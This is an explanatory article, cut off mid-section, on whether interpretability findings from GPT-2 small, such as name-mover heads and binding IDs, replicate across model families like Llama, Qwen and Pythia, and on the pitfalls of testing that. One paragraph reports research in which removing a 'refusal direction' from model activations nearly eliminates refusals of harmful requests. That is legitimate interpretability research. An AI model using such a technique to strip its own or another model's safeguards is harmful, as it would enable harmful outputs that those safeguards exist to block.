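# Cross-family replication of mechanisms found in pretrained language models

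## What it means for a mechanism to reappear in another language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers identify which internal parts carry which information and test how altering a part changes the output. A mechanism is a described piece of that computation, such as a component that finds a name earlier in a sentence and repeats it. Researchers usually describe a mechanism in only one, two or three models, because the work is slow and needs full access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Much of the classic work concerns GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

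Almost everyone who studies GPT-2 small wants to learn about language models in general, or about some larger model that nobody outside the company can open. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem. Researchers study one trained model and draw conclusions about a population, but the field has no clear idea of what a representative sample of language models would be. Researchers are also tempted to extrapolate because direct analysis of large models still takes a lot of resources and is often partial, as *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) points out. Another reason is the hope of using these findings for safety, to which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace many studies in the field. They also describe recent calls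 for claims that other people can falsify and reproduce.

Replication tests whether a mechanism is present in a model that the original study did not use. If mechanisms replicate in every model, researchers can catalogue them once. Otherwise, it makes more sense to study the few models that matter most, although these change every year.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model receives text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector called the token's embedding. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer computes something from the sum and adds its result back. In Meta's Llama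 3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 entries.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and for any head there are two separate things to know: where it looks and what it writes. To settle where, the head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at every position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that position gets. What the head writes depends on other weights, which turn the vector at the attended position into the head's output. In symbols, the output at position $i$ is

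$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention from position $i$ to position $j$, $x_j$ is the residual stream at $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output weights. Queries and keys determine $A$ and nothing else. Two heads can therefore attend to the same name while one raises that name's score and the other lowers it.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers apply a nonlinear function to each position separately, so they cannot move information between positions. For example, an MLP layer might take the vector at "Paris" and add a component that later layers can use as "in France". Models alternate attention and MLP layers, and each pair shares one layer number.

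At the end, an output matrix, also called the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next. A model with no layers has only the embedding and the output matrix, so it can only guess the next token from the current one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack".

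### The milk sentence and three interventions

A standard test sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store" and ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification and worked out how GPT-2 small solves it. They propose that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. They attribute this process to 26 attention heads, and its last step mainly to three "name mover" heads, which attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

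The evidence that the name mover heads copy names is fairly direct. These heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. When Wang and colleagues passed single names through each one's value and output weights, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study, reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on its own prompts, so it isn't safe to compare scores from different papers, even for the same model.

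Three techniques come up constantly in this kind of work.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with the activation from another run. For example, a researcher can run the model on the milk sentence and on a version where John does the giving, paste one head's output from the second run into the first, and check whether the model now gives "Mary" the higher probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that pasting activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting in the other direction tests whether they are necessary for it.

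Ablation removes a component's contribution. One could set the output of name mover 9.9 to zero and measure how much John's lead over Mary shrinks. But zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant, so Wang and colleagues instead replace the head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is the answer while preserving the fact that a name should come next.

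The logit lens applies a model's output matrix to an intermediate activation, as if the model stopped there. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses it on the phrase "All's fair in love and" and finds that, partway through GPT-2 small, the leading candidates for the next word include a second "love".

### Four levels of sameness

"The same mechanism" can mean quite different things, and papers do not always say which. Trott lists five respects in which components of two models might correspond: function, position, timing during training, relations to other components, and place in the space of weights. Timing needs saved copies of the model from the middle of training, which most developers do not release. For comparisons between finished models from different developers, four levels cover most of the claims people make:

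- Existence: the new model has components or directions that meet the mechanism's definition.
- Causal role: intervening on those components changes behaviour as the original account predicts.
- Internal detail: the same intermediate variables pass through the same kinds of component in the same order.
- Position: the components sit at a similar relative depth in the network.

An invented example shows how some of these can hold without others. Suppose someone finds a "bracket head" in model A, which has 12 layers. Head 5.3 attends to the most recent bracket that is still open and raises the logit of the matching closing bracket. It depends on two earlier heads. The first records, at each closing bracket, which opening bracket it matches. The second copies that information to the current position, where it goes into the query of 5.3, so that 5.3 skips opening brackets that are already closed.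 Model B comes from another developer and has 32 layers.

A search through B finds head 21.14, which attends to the most recent open bracket in nearly every test sentence, so the claim holds for existence. The next step is to ablate the head. If B still closes its brackets correctly, either the claim fails for causal role or another component has compensated for the loss, which takes more work to rule out. If the ablation impairs bracket closing, and pasting in the head's output from a sentence with a square bracket makes B produce a square one, the claim holds for causal role too. Many papers would report a replication at this point.

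Suppose patching B's earlier layers turns up no information about bracket pairs. Instead, those layers compute how many brackets are open at each position, and head 21.14 attends to the latest opening bracket whose count equals the count at the current position. The two models' heads then do the same job through different computations, so they don't match in internal detail. They don't match in position either, since layer 5 of 12 is about 42% of the way up and layer 21 of 32 is about 66%. Even a match in position would be weak evidence by itself, because two unrelated heads can easily sit at the same relative depth.

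Earlier work had traced chat models' refusal of harmful requests to a single direction in the residual stream. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a direction in four Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba and one Granite 3.1 model from IBM by subtracting each model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction of the same kind made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. These results show that a refusal direction exists and has a causal role in both model families.

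The position of the removed direction is less uniform. It comes from about halfway through the layers in all four Qwen models and from layer 14 of 40 in Granite. The experiment doesn't show which components produce the direction or how later layers turn it into a refusal. In two SmolLM2 models, from the company Hugging Face, no candidate direction made the model refuse even half of the harmless requests. Those two models refuse only 6% and 48% of harmful requests to begin with, so there may have been less of a mechanism to find.

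### Why head numbers do not carry over

A name-copying head such as 9.9 can't be found in a new model by its number, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. The outputs of the heads in a layer add up, so swapping heads 3 and 7, along with their weights, wouldn't change what the model computes. Training from a different random start puts the same functions in different heads.

He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture from a Stanford project called Mistral (no relation to the company Mistral AI), which differ from each other only in random seed. All six choose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. For each model, they looked for the smallest set of heads that switches the model's preference in more than 90% of 2,048 sentence pairs when the heads' outputs are patched in from a sentence with the other answer.

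GPT-2 small needs three heads: 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Each of the five Stanford models needs two, and the pair is different in each. One of the pairs includes head 10.7. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 lowers the score of the right answer, and McDougall and colleagues show that its main role there is to lower the scores of tokens that the model is about to repeat.

The layer number is another matter, since layers run in a fixed order. Every one of the six sets includes a head from layer 8. Even so, the agreement is loose. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-style models many times over from different seeds and looked, for each head, for the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern. In an 8-layer model the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5, so the middle of the network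 is where counterparts are hardest to find. Trott followed heads that attend to the immediately preceding token through nine seeds of four Pythia models, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. They formed at nearly the same moment in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but not reliably in the same place: in the smallest model the strongest such heads tended to sit in layer 3 or in layer 4, depending on the seed. (He measured attention patterns only, so this is evidence about existence and position, and says nothing on causal role.)

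The gap can be much wider between families. *What, Where, and How* (2026) finds that the layers representing the structure of program code come early in a DeepSeek model and late in a Qwen model.

Directions in the residual stream do not carry over between models either. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. So entry 200 of the vector in one model need not correspond to entry 200 in another, and a researcher looking for a known direction in a new model has to derive it again from that model's activations.

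### The families

A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name with a common recipe. Nine families account for most of the replication evidence, but they are not independent samples, because many were trained on overlapping web text and some on each other's outputs.

| Family | Developer | First release | Attention and MLP within a layer | Keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
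| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | in sequence | separate for each head |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 2021 | in parallel | separate |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 2023 | in parallel | separate |
| Llama | Meta | 2023 | in sequence | shared in all Llama 3 models |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 2023 | in sequence | shared |
| Gemma | Google | 2024 | in sequence | shared from Gemma 2 on |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 2023 | in sequence | shared from Qwen2 on |
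| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | 2024 | in sequence | separate in the 7B models, shared at 32B |
| Phi | Microsoft | 2023 | in parallel up to Phi-2, then in sequence | separate up to Phi-2, shared in most later models |

The design choices in both columns affect what a replication can find. When attention and the MLP run in parallel, they receive the same input, so the MLP cannot use the output of attention heads in the same layer. Pythia has this design, so an explanation in which a head moves a name and the same layer's MLP then transforms it would have to be changed to apply to Pythia, even if the rest of it fits.

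Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, and Gemma 2-2B has 8 and 4, according to *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026). Because of this sharing, counts of "important heads" can mislead. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) ablated heads one after another on the name task. Ablating one head removed at least 80% of performance in each of three Qwen2.5 models, while three Pythia models needed two to five ablations to lose as much. He concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates the mechanism in fewer heads, though he notes that the two families also differ in data and tokenizer.

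The comparison is weaker than it looks because one key-value head in Qwen2.5-7B serves seven query heads, so removing it is a much larger ablation than removing one head in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen models, removing a head in layer 0 does the most damage to both the name task and factual recall. Since the head is in the first layer and affects two unrelated tasks, the model may well need it to process any text, and the ablation gives no reason to call it a name mover.

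## How a known mechanism is tested in a new model family

To test whether a Llama or Qwen model has name mover heads like those in GPT-2 small, a researcher has to start from behaviour, because head numbers don't correspond across models. The researcher checks that the new model can do the task, rebuilds the prompts for its tokenizer, and restates the claim in terms of a role that any head could fill. The researcher then scores every head, intervenes on the highest-scoring ones, and repeats the intervention on random heads and on fresh prompts. Small differences between model families can invalidate any of these steps, sometimes without producing an error message.

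### Checking ability and rebuilding the prompts

If a model can't do a task, failing to find the mechanism for that task in the model means very little. For this reason, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, test each model only on tasks it can do with reasonable accuracy.

Accuracy depends on how it is measured, though. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested OLMoE 1B-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the name task. The right name was the model's top prediction on only 58.6% of prompts, but it scored higher than the wrong name on 99.6%. On about 41% of prompts, a function word or punctuation mark ranked above both names, so the lower figure mostly reflects whether the model predicts a name at all.

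It also helps to run the original model on the new prompts, since its result on the task is already known. When Xu did this, GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 57% of prompts, against the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found. Xu concludes that GPT-2 small can't do the task, but such a large gap for the same model on very similar sentences more likely comes from the prompts or from how the code fed them in. It would have been worth finding the cause before moving on to other models.

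Tokenizers also complicate the test, because activation patching usually swaps activations position by position, so the token at position 7 has to play the same part in both prompts. If a tokenizer keeps "John" whole and splits a rarer name in two, every token after the name shifts by one position. Xu avoided this by using only words that are single tokens in all three tokenizers studied, which left 42 names but limited the test to common words. Xu also dropped years that begin with 19, because all three tokenizers merge their digits differently from those of other years. Numbers are even harder to handle because Llama 3's tokenizer keeps numbers of up to three digits whole, while Qwen2.5's splits every number into single digits.

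Many tokenizers also put a special start-of-text token before the prompt. In *Is there no BOS token?*, Hugging Face user viktoroo found that Llama 3's tokenizer turns the word "test" into two tokens, one of them the start token, while SmolLM2's produces only one. When a head has nothing useful to attend to, its attention tends to go to the first token, whatever it is. Without a start token, that is the first real word, which in a name task may well be a name. The interpretability library TransformerLens adds a start token by default, even for models trained without one. According to its documentation, some tokenizers, including Llama's, split the text differently depending on whether the tokenizer or the user adds the token. It is therefore safer to print the tokens for every model.

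### Restating the claim and scoring the heads

A name mover might be defined by its role, without mentioning layer 9, as a head that attends from the last position to the name that occurs only once and whose output raises that name's logit.

The original account may also contain assumptions about GPT-2's design that are easier to overlook. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so information about position sits in the residual stream from the start. The other families discussed here use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. If $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $k_j$ the key at position $j$, and $R_n$ the rotation for position $n$, the match between them is

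$$(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j$$

so it depends on how far apart the two tokens are. An experiment that swaps GPT-2's position vectors has no direct equivalent in Llama. It is also no longer possible to tell from a head's query and key weights alone which tokens it matches, because the answer changes with distance. For Pythia, the restated claim also has to allow for parallel attention and MLP layers.

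The score then has to measure whether a head performs the role. Xu scores name movers by dividing a head's attention to the right name by its attention to the wrong one. This is quick to compute and works in any family, but it tests only half of the definition, since a head can attend to a name and still lower its logit. Testing the other half requires converting the head's output into logits, as Wang and colleagues did, and normalisation complicates that conversion. Models rescale the residual stream before each layer and again before the output matrix. GPT-2 and Pythia subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, while Llama, Mistral and Qwen only divide by the root mean square. Gemma 2 also rescales the combined output of each attention layer before adding it to the stream, so one head's contribution depends on the outputs of the other heads in that layer.

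Scores for MLP neurons need even more care. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a neuron's value is a weighted sum of its inputs passed through a curve that flattens negative numbers to nearly zero, so "inactive" has a natural meaning. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma use gated MLPs, in which each value is a product:

$$a = \sigma(w_g \cdot x)\,(w_u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w_g$ and $w_u$ are two sets of weights, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The product can be large and negative, so a rule that counts only positive neurons as active misses many active neurons. *What, Where, and How* used a filter to keep only neurons that respond to at least 80% of the variations on a prompt. In two gated models, the filter removed nothing because every neuron that passed the size threshold responded to all the variations. The choice of cut-off also matters, and later work on retrieval heads changed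 the original study's score threshold.

### Intervening, with something to compare against

Attempts to test a mechanism in a new model family often run into coding errors before any scientific problem. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, notes that the layers of GPT-2 and Llama have different names in Hugging Face's transformers library, which most researchers use to load models. Version 4.54 of that library caused a worse problem, because Llama and Qwen layers began returning a plain tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple containing the tensor. Code that took the first item of the tuple to get the activations now gets them for only the first prompt in the batch, and raises no error. Many interpretability experiments had silent bugs as a result. Dumas's library gives layers the same names in every family and runs checks when a model loads, for example that each position's attention adds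 up to 1 and that an intervention changes the output. He notes that subtler bugs can get through these basic checks.

A search tool can also fail on a new family without any such change. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that the original code for ACDC, a standard automated search, failed on Pythia models, so they switched to another implementation.

Another option is to rebuild each model in a common format, as TransformerLens did for years. Dumas objects that a rebuilt model may not behave exactly like the original. This is less of a problem now that TransformerLens runs on the original Hugging Face weights by default.

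In Llama 3.1-8B, which uses grouped-query attention, four query heads share each set of keys and values. TransformerLens stores the shared weights once but copies them for each query head when a user requests them, so there seem to be 32 sets. A script that ranks heads by their key weights would then list the same weights four times and might count them as four separate findings. Changing a stored set of key weights affects all four heads that share it.

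Once the code works, ablating the best-scoring heads shows whether the task depends on them, unless other heads make up for the loss. Removing any five heads may do some damage, so Xu compares each ablation with ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers. One random set is too few for a reliable comparison. In OLMo 1B, also from the Allen Institute, ablating the five chosen heads lowered accuracy by 32 points, while ablating one random set raised it by 5 points, which Xu at first described as an infinite difference in specificity. Ablating ten random sets lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, so ablating the chosen heads did about five times as much damage, which is still a clear effect.

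Comparisons in layer 0 call for extra caution because heads there do basic processing of the input. On a task of continuing sequences such as days or months, ablating OLMo's five best-scoring heads lowered accuracy by 81 points, while ablating random heads in the same layer lowered it by 58.

Researchers need separate prompts for picking the heads and for the final test. Rai and colleagues search on 600 prompts for each version of a task and test on 200 others, and Makou and colleagues keep a third set for choosing the cut-off. Researchers should also publish every score they tried, including those that yielded nothing. Otherwise someone could test ten definitions of a name mover, report the one that worked, and call it a replication.

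### When the heads that look right aren't the ones that matter

Xu's study is a good test of the whole procedure because it applies the same scores to three models, each with about 1 billion active parameters, on four tasks. Pythia 1B was trained on the Pile, a text collection, while OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B were trained on DCLM, a different web collection. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 64 small MLPs and uses eight of them for each token.

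For the name task, Xu looked for four kinds of head. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. From the last position, name movers attend to the correct name, and S-inhibition heads attend to the name that occurs twice. In Wang and colleagues' account, S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to that repeated name. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating each set. The figures for random heads are averages over ten draws.

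| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Top five name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random heads in the same layers | +2.7 | −9.6 | −0.5 |
| Top five S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random heads in the same layers | −4.4 | −6.6 | −10.6 |

All three models contain heads that attend to the right name, but ablating those heads clearly hurts performance in only one of them. In Pythia, ablation slightly improves performance, and in OLMo the loss of 17 points is within one standard deviation of the random result. A test based only on attention patterns would have identified name movers in all three models.

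The accuracy figures also obscure some effects. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition heads leaves accuracy unchanged but cuts the right name's average lead over the wrong one from 3.95 logits to 0.95. In Pythia, ablating the name movers and the S-inhibition heads together lowers accuracy by 53 points and reverses the model's preference, so the name movers do have some effect. Xu classes them as "correlates", meaning heads with the right attention pattern and no causal role, but that label looks too strong given the joint ablation.

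The clearest failure of a score came on another task, in which the model should complete "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in" with Anna's city. Pythia got 49% right, but ablating the five heads that attended most to the correct city raised its accuracy to 86%. Four of the five mostly attend to the first token, and Xu argues that their output interferes with the task. When he excluded such heads from the search, ablating the new top five reduced accuracy by 16 points, so these heads do help. The same fix failed in OLMo, where 78% of all heads mostly attend to the first token. All five of OLMo's top heads were of this kind, but three of them helped with the task, and the replacement heads had no effect. Xu advises ablating each chosen head separately. The Pythia result also complicates the rule about checking ability first, because the model looked nearly incapable until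 the interfering heads were ablated.

Xu's main conclusion is that the recipe carries over between families but the circuit does not, because no two of the twelve combinations share the same most important type of head with a similar effect size. This is somewhat overstated. On the city task, previous-token heads matter most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and ablating them lowers the score by 32 and 38 points respectively, which most readers would consider similar effects.

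Another problem, which Xu acknowledges, is that each family contributes only one trained model. In an earlier experiment, Xu compared six random seeds of one small model and found that different heads became the induction heads from seed to seed. That experiment compared individual heads rather than types of head, but it leaves open how much of the variation between the three larger models would also appear between two copies of Pythia 1B trained from different seeds.

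### How much results vary inside a single model

One doesn't need a second model to see results change. Much of this evidence concerns circuits, meaning sets of components and the connections between them, or edges, that together carry out a task. A common test of a circuit replaces everything outside it with activations from a prompt that has a different answer. Rai and colleagues measure the result as

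$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the right answer's lead over the wrong one, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, with changes such as three people instead of two or letters instead of names. In each of GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they found a circuit for every variant the model could do. They tested each circuit on other variants of the same task in the same model. A transfer failed if the circuit performed worse on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than resampling the test prompts could explain.

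Only 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. Results differed greatly by task, with all nine pairs of copying tasks transferring both ways, compared with 3 of 21 for the name task. In one Qwen example, the prompt lists eight objects and the boxes they are in. The circuit for retrieving the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts that asked about that object and 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth.

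A circuit with high faithfulness can still contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama using a mix of addition problems and the box task. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, while the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task. Most of the mixed circuit's edges also appeared in at least one of the two single-task circuits, so the search had apparently combined two mechanisms.

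Makou and colleagues used a fixed copying task, in which the model should predict D after A B C D … A B C, and changed only how common the words were. They ran ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested each model on four bands of word frequency and a mixed condition, and ran each search three times with fresh prompts, which gave 75 circuits. Each circuit outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size.

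The circuits for rare and common words differed, but circuits from repeated searches on the same condition differed nearly as much. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from the same condition shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges, and two from different conditions shared 36.6%. Of the edges specific to one condition, 87–93% appeared in only one of the three searches. The edges common to all five conditions were much more stable, and 57–82% of them appeared in all three.

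The differences had little effect on what the circuits did. On the prompts of another search, a circuit's accuracy was between 0.99 and 1.02 times the original. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. To check that their method could detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small models with two separate rules, and the method detected the specialisation.

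One study finds that changing the prompts changes the mechanism and the other finds that it doesn't, but they changed the prompts in different ways. A passive sentence or a third person may well require extra computation that a rare word doesn't. Both studies find that comparing edge lists is a poor test. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.54 for circuits that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred only one way.

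Scoring rules can also change results substantially. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. If one team reports a faithful circuit in Llama under the looser rule and another reports a poor one in Qwen under the stricter rule, the difference may come from the scoring rules rather than the models.

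Suppose ablating the name mover heads lowers performance by 40 points in a Llama model and 25 in a Qwen model. If rewording the prompts changes the Llama result by 20 points, the gap between the two models is not evidence that the families use different mechanisms. To claim a difference, a researcher needs several searches and several phrasings in each model, and ideally more than one seed. This kind of noise tends to hide similarities, so a match is easier to trust, as long as a high score is unlikely to occur by chance.

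### One family over the course of training

The Pythia models are useful here because EleutherAI released 154 saved copies of each from different points in training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used these copies to follow the name task and three others over 300 billion tokens of training, and found circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

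The detailed analysis of the name task included a head only if it scored above 10% on a test of its supposed role and ablating it reduced the right name's lead. Path patching, which changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections alone, then measured how much each step of the process depended on these heads. The steps resemble those in GPT-2 small. The measured shares were mostly above 50%, and name movers and copy suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of the last step, which determines the output name. These figures stayed stable after the circuit had formed.

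Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, but accuracy held up because other heads took over. So a search for particular heads can fail even in the same model a little later in training, while a search for the role still succeeds.

Some details also differed. The 160-million-parameter model didn't use duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence, though larger models did. Copy suppression heads, which reduce the right name's lead in GPT-2 small, increased it in Pythia by lowering the wrong name's score.

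These results appear to conflict with Xu's finding that ablating name movers in Pythia 1B slightly improves performance, but differences in method could explain this. Tigges and colleagues measured the lead of one name over the other and left out any head whose ablation increased it. Xu chose heads by attention alone, so his five name movers could include some that lower the model's score for the name they attend to. Running both procedures on the same model would settle the matter with fairly little effort, but nobody seems to have done so.

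Tigges and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their findings. All Pythia models share an architecture and training data, so agreement among them can't show whether the findings would hold in another family. Harder tasks may also allow a greater variety of solutions.

### Which kinds of agreement to expect

Trott tries to make such expectations explicit by distinguishing five kinds of correspondence: function, position, timing, relations, and place in the space of weights. He considers only function strictly necessary. Of the four levels used here, function covers existence and causal role. Relations, such as an induction head's dependence on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, come closest to internal detail.

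His test on previous-token heads in Pythia puts numbers on two of the five, timing and position. The score for head $h$ on a sentence of $n$ tokens is its average attention to the preceding token:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to the one before. Trott took the highest score in each model at 16 points in training. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. Growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of one size and at 0.95 between sizes, and larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly. Layer position showed only a loose tendency towards the middle of the network.

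This is about the easiest case to test, because previous-token heads are simple and obviously useful for predicting text, and all these models were trained on the same data. If timing had varied widely even here, there would have been little hope of generalising about more complicated mechanisms. Trott also considers the objection that automated tools might soon map each new model from scratch, making generalisation unnecessary. He replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the maps differ.

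### Code structure in DeepSeek and Qwen

*What, Where, and How* directly compares models from two families, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (28 layers) and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (32 layers). It separates what the models represent from where they represent it. The study covers 58 Python constructs, such as loops and imports, and 57 Rust constructs.

For each construct, one set of prompts uses it in working code and another has the same keyword in a string, comment or variable name. Let $A$ be the set of neurons active in every prompt of the first set and $B$ the same for the second. The main measure is the share of $A$ that responds to the construct and not merely to the word:

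$$\frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

Broadly the same constructs have a high share in both models. The rank correlation between the models is 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, the share peaks around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen, or 61–68% of the way up, and at layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, about 20% of the way up. Within each model, the peak is in roughly the same layers for both languages, so the gap doesn't come from one odd set of prompts. A researcher who searched DeepSeek only at Qwen's best layer would miss the peak.

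The claim "early in DeepSeek, late in Qwen" is less certain because it depends on using a share rather than a count. The order reverses when the study counts the neurons in $A$ for six Python keywords. Qwen's count jumps at layers 2 to 3, while DeepSeek's stays near zero until layers 10 to 12. For those keywords, DeepSeek's early peak is therefore a large share of very few neurons. The study also uses the same activation threshold of 0.5 for both models, which might select quite different numbers of neurons if one model has larger activations.

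The causal test covers only Qwen with Python. For `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert`, removing the neurons specific to the construct hurt prediction more in working code than in strings and comments, and the effect was clearly larger than when random neurons were removed. Results were marginal for two more constructs, and for `break`, removing random neurons had the larger effect. DeepSeek's early layers have not yet been tested this way, and this is the step where problems arose with Pythia's name movers.

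## Binding IDs in LLaMA and Pythia

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) introduced binding IDs in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* and studied them in two model families, Pythia and the original LLaMA. They found what looks like the same mechanism in both, and suggested that large language models may be converging on shared internal solutions.

The standard prompt states that "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", then asks which city one of them lives in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, a model has to know which person goes with which country, not just which people and countries the text mentions. This is the binding problem. The model's weights can hold the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the pairing of Bob with Thailand exists only in this prompt, so the model has to store it in its activations.

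The model could link Alice to France in several ways. On reaching "France", it could copy "Alice" into the residual stream there, so that the country's activation records whose country it is. It could also store nothing about the pairing and, when asked, look for the country that follows the name.

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model instead gives both members of a pair a matching label, the binding ID. If $e$ is the name (the entity) in pair $k$, and $a$ is the country (the attribute), the activations at those two tokens are

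$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $Z$ is the residual stream at that token across all layers, $f_E$ and $f_A$ give the vectors for the content, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the label vectors. Alice and France get $k=0$, and Bob and Thailand get $k=1$. The labels would be the same if the prompt were about Carol and Japan. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose label has the same $k$ as Bob's. The vectors $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$ don't have to be equal, as long as later layers treat them as a match.

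### Swapping and moving activations

Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B and prompts in which every name and country is a single token. Each intervention changed a token's activations in every layer at once and left the rest of the stored context unchanged. The tests therefore show what the stored activations contain, but not how the model computed them. The token right after a name also carried binding information, so the researchers always changed both tokens.

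The hypothesis predicts factorizability, meaning that the only information in each activation that affects the answer is its own content and label. If another prompt begins with someone who lives in the capital of Italy, pasting its activation for "Italy" over the one for "France" should make the model answer "Rome" for Alice and leave its answer for Bob unchanged. LLaMA-30B behaved this way. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the name as well as the country, the model gave the new country's capital for the new name, and its predictions for Alice became roughly uniform.

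A model that selects the nearest country after a name would also pass this test, because the pasted activation has the same position as the one it replaced. To rule that out, Feng and Steinhardt altered the rotary position encoding, which changes an activation's apparent position but not its content. They gradually shifted the positions of the two names until they had swapped, then did the same with the two countries.

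If the model matched pairs by position, fully trading positions should have reversed its answers. Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries gradually made whichever appeared later slightly more likely, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias unrelated to binding and correct for it by subtracting each country's median score across the questions. That seems fair, since the correction doesn't use the right answer, but it means their accuracy figures measure how well the model tells the pairs apart, which isn't quite the same as how often its top answer is right.

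The test rules out a simple lookup by rotary position, but the label could still encode order because the first pair always gets label 0. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later argued that the activations carry order information that affects binding.

### Switching the labels

The most direct test changes a label and leaves the content alone. The label vectors themselves are unknown, but their difference can be estimated:

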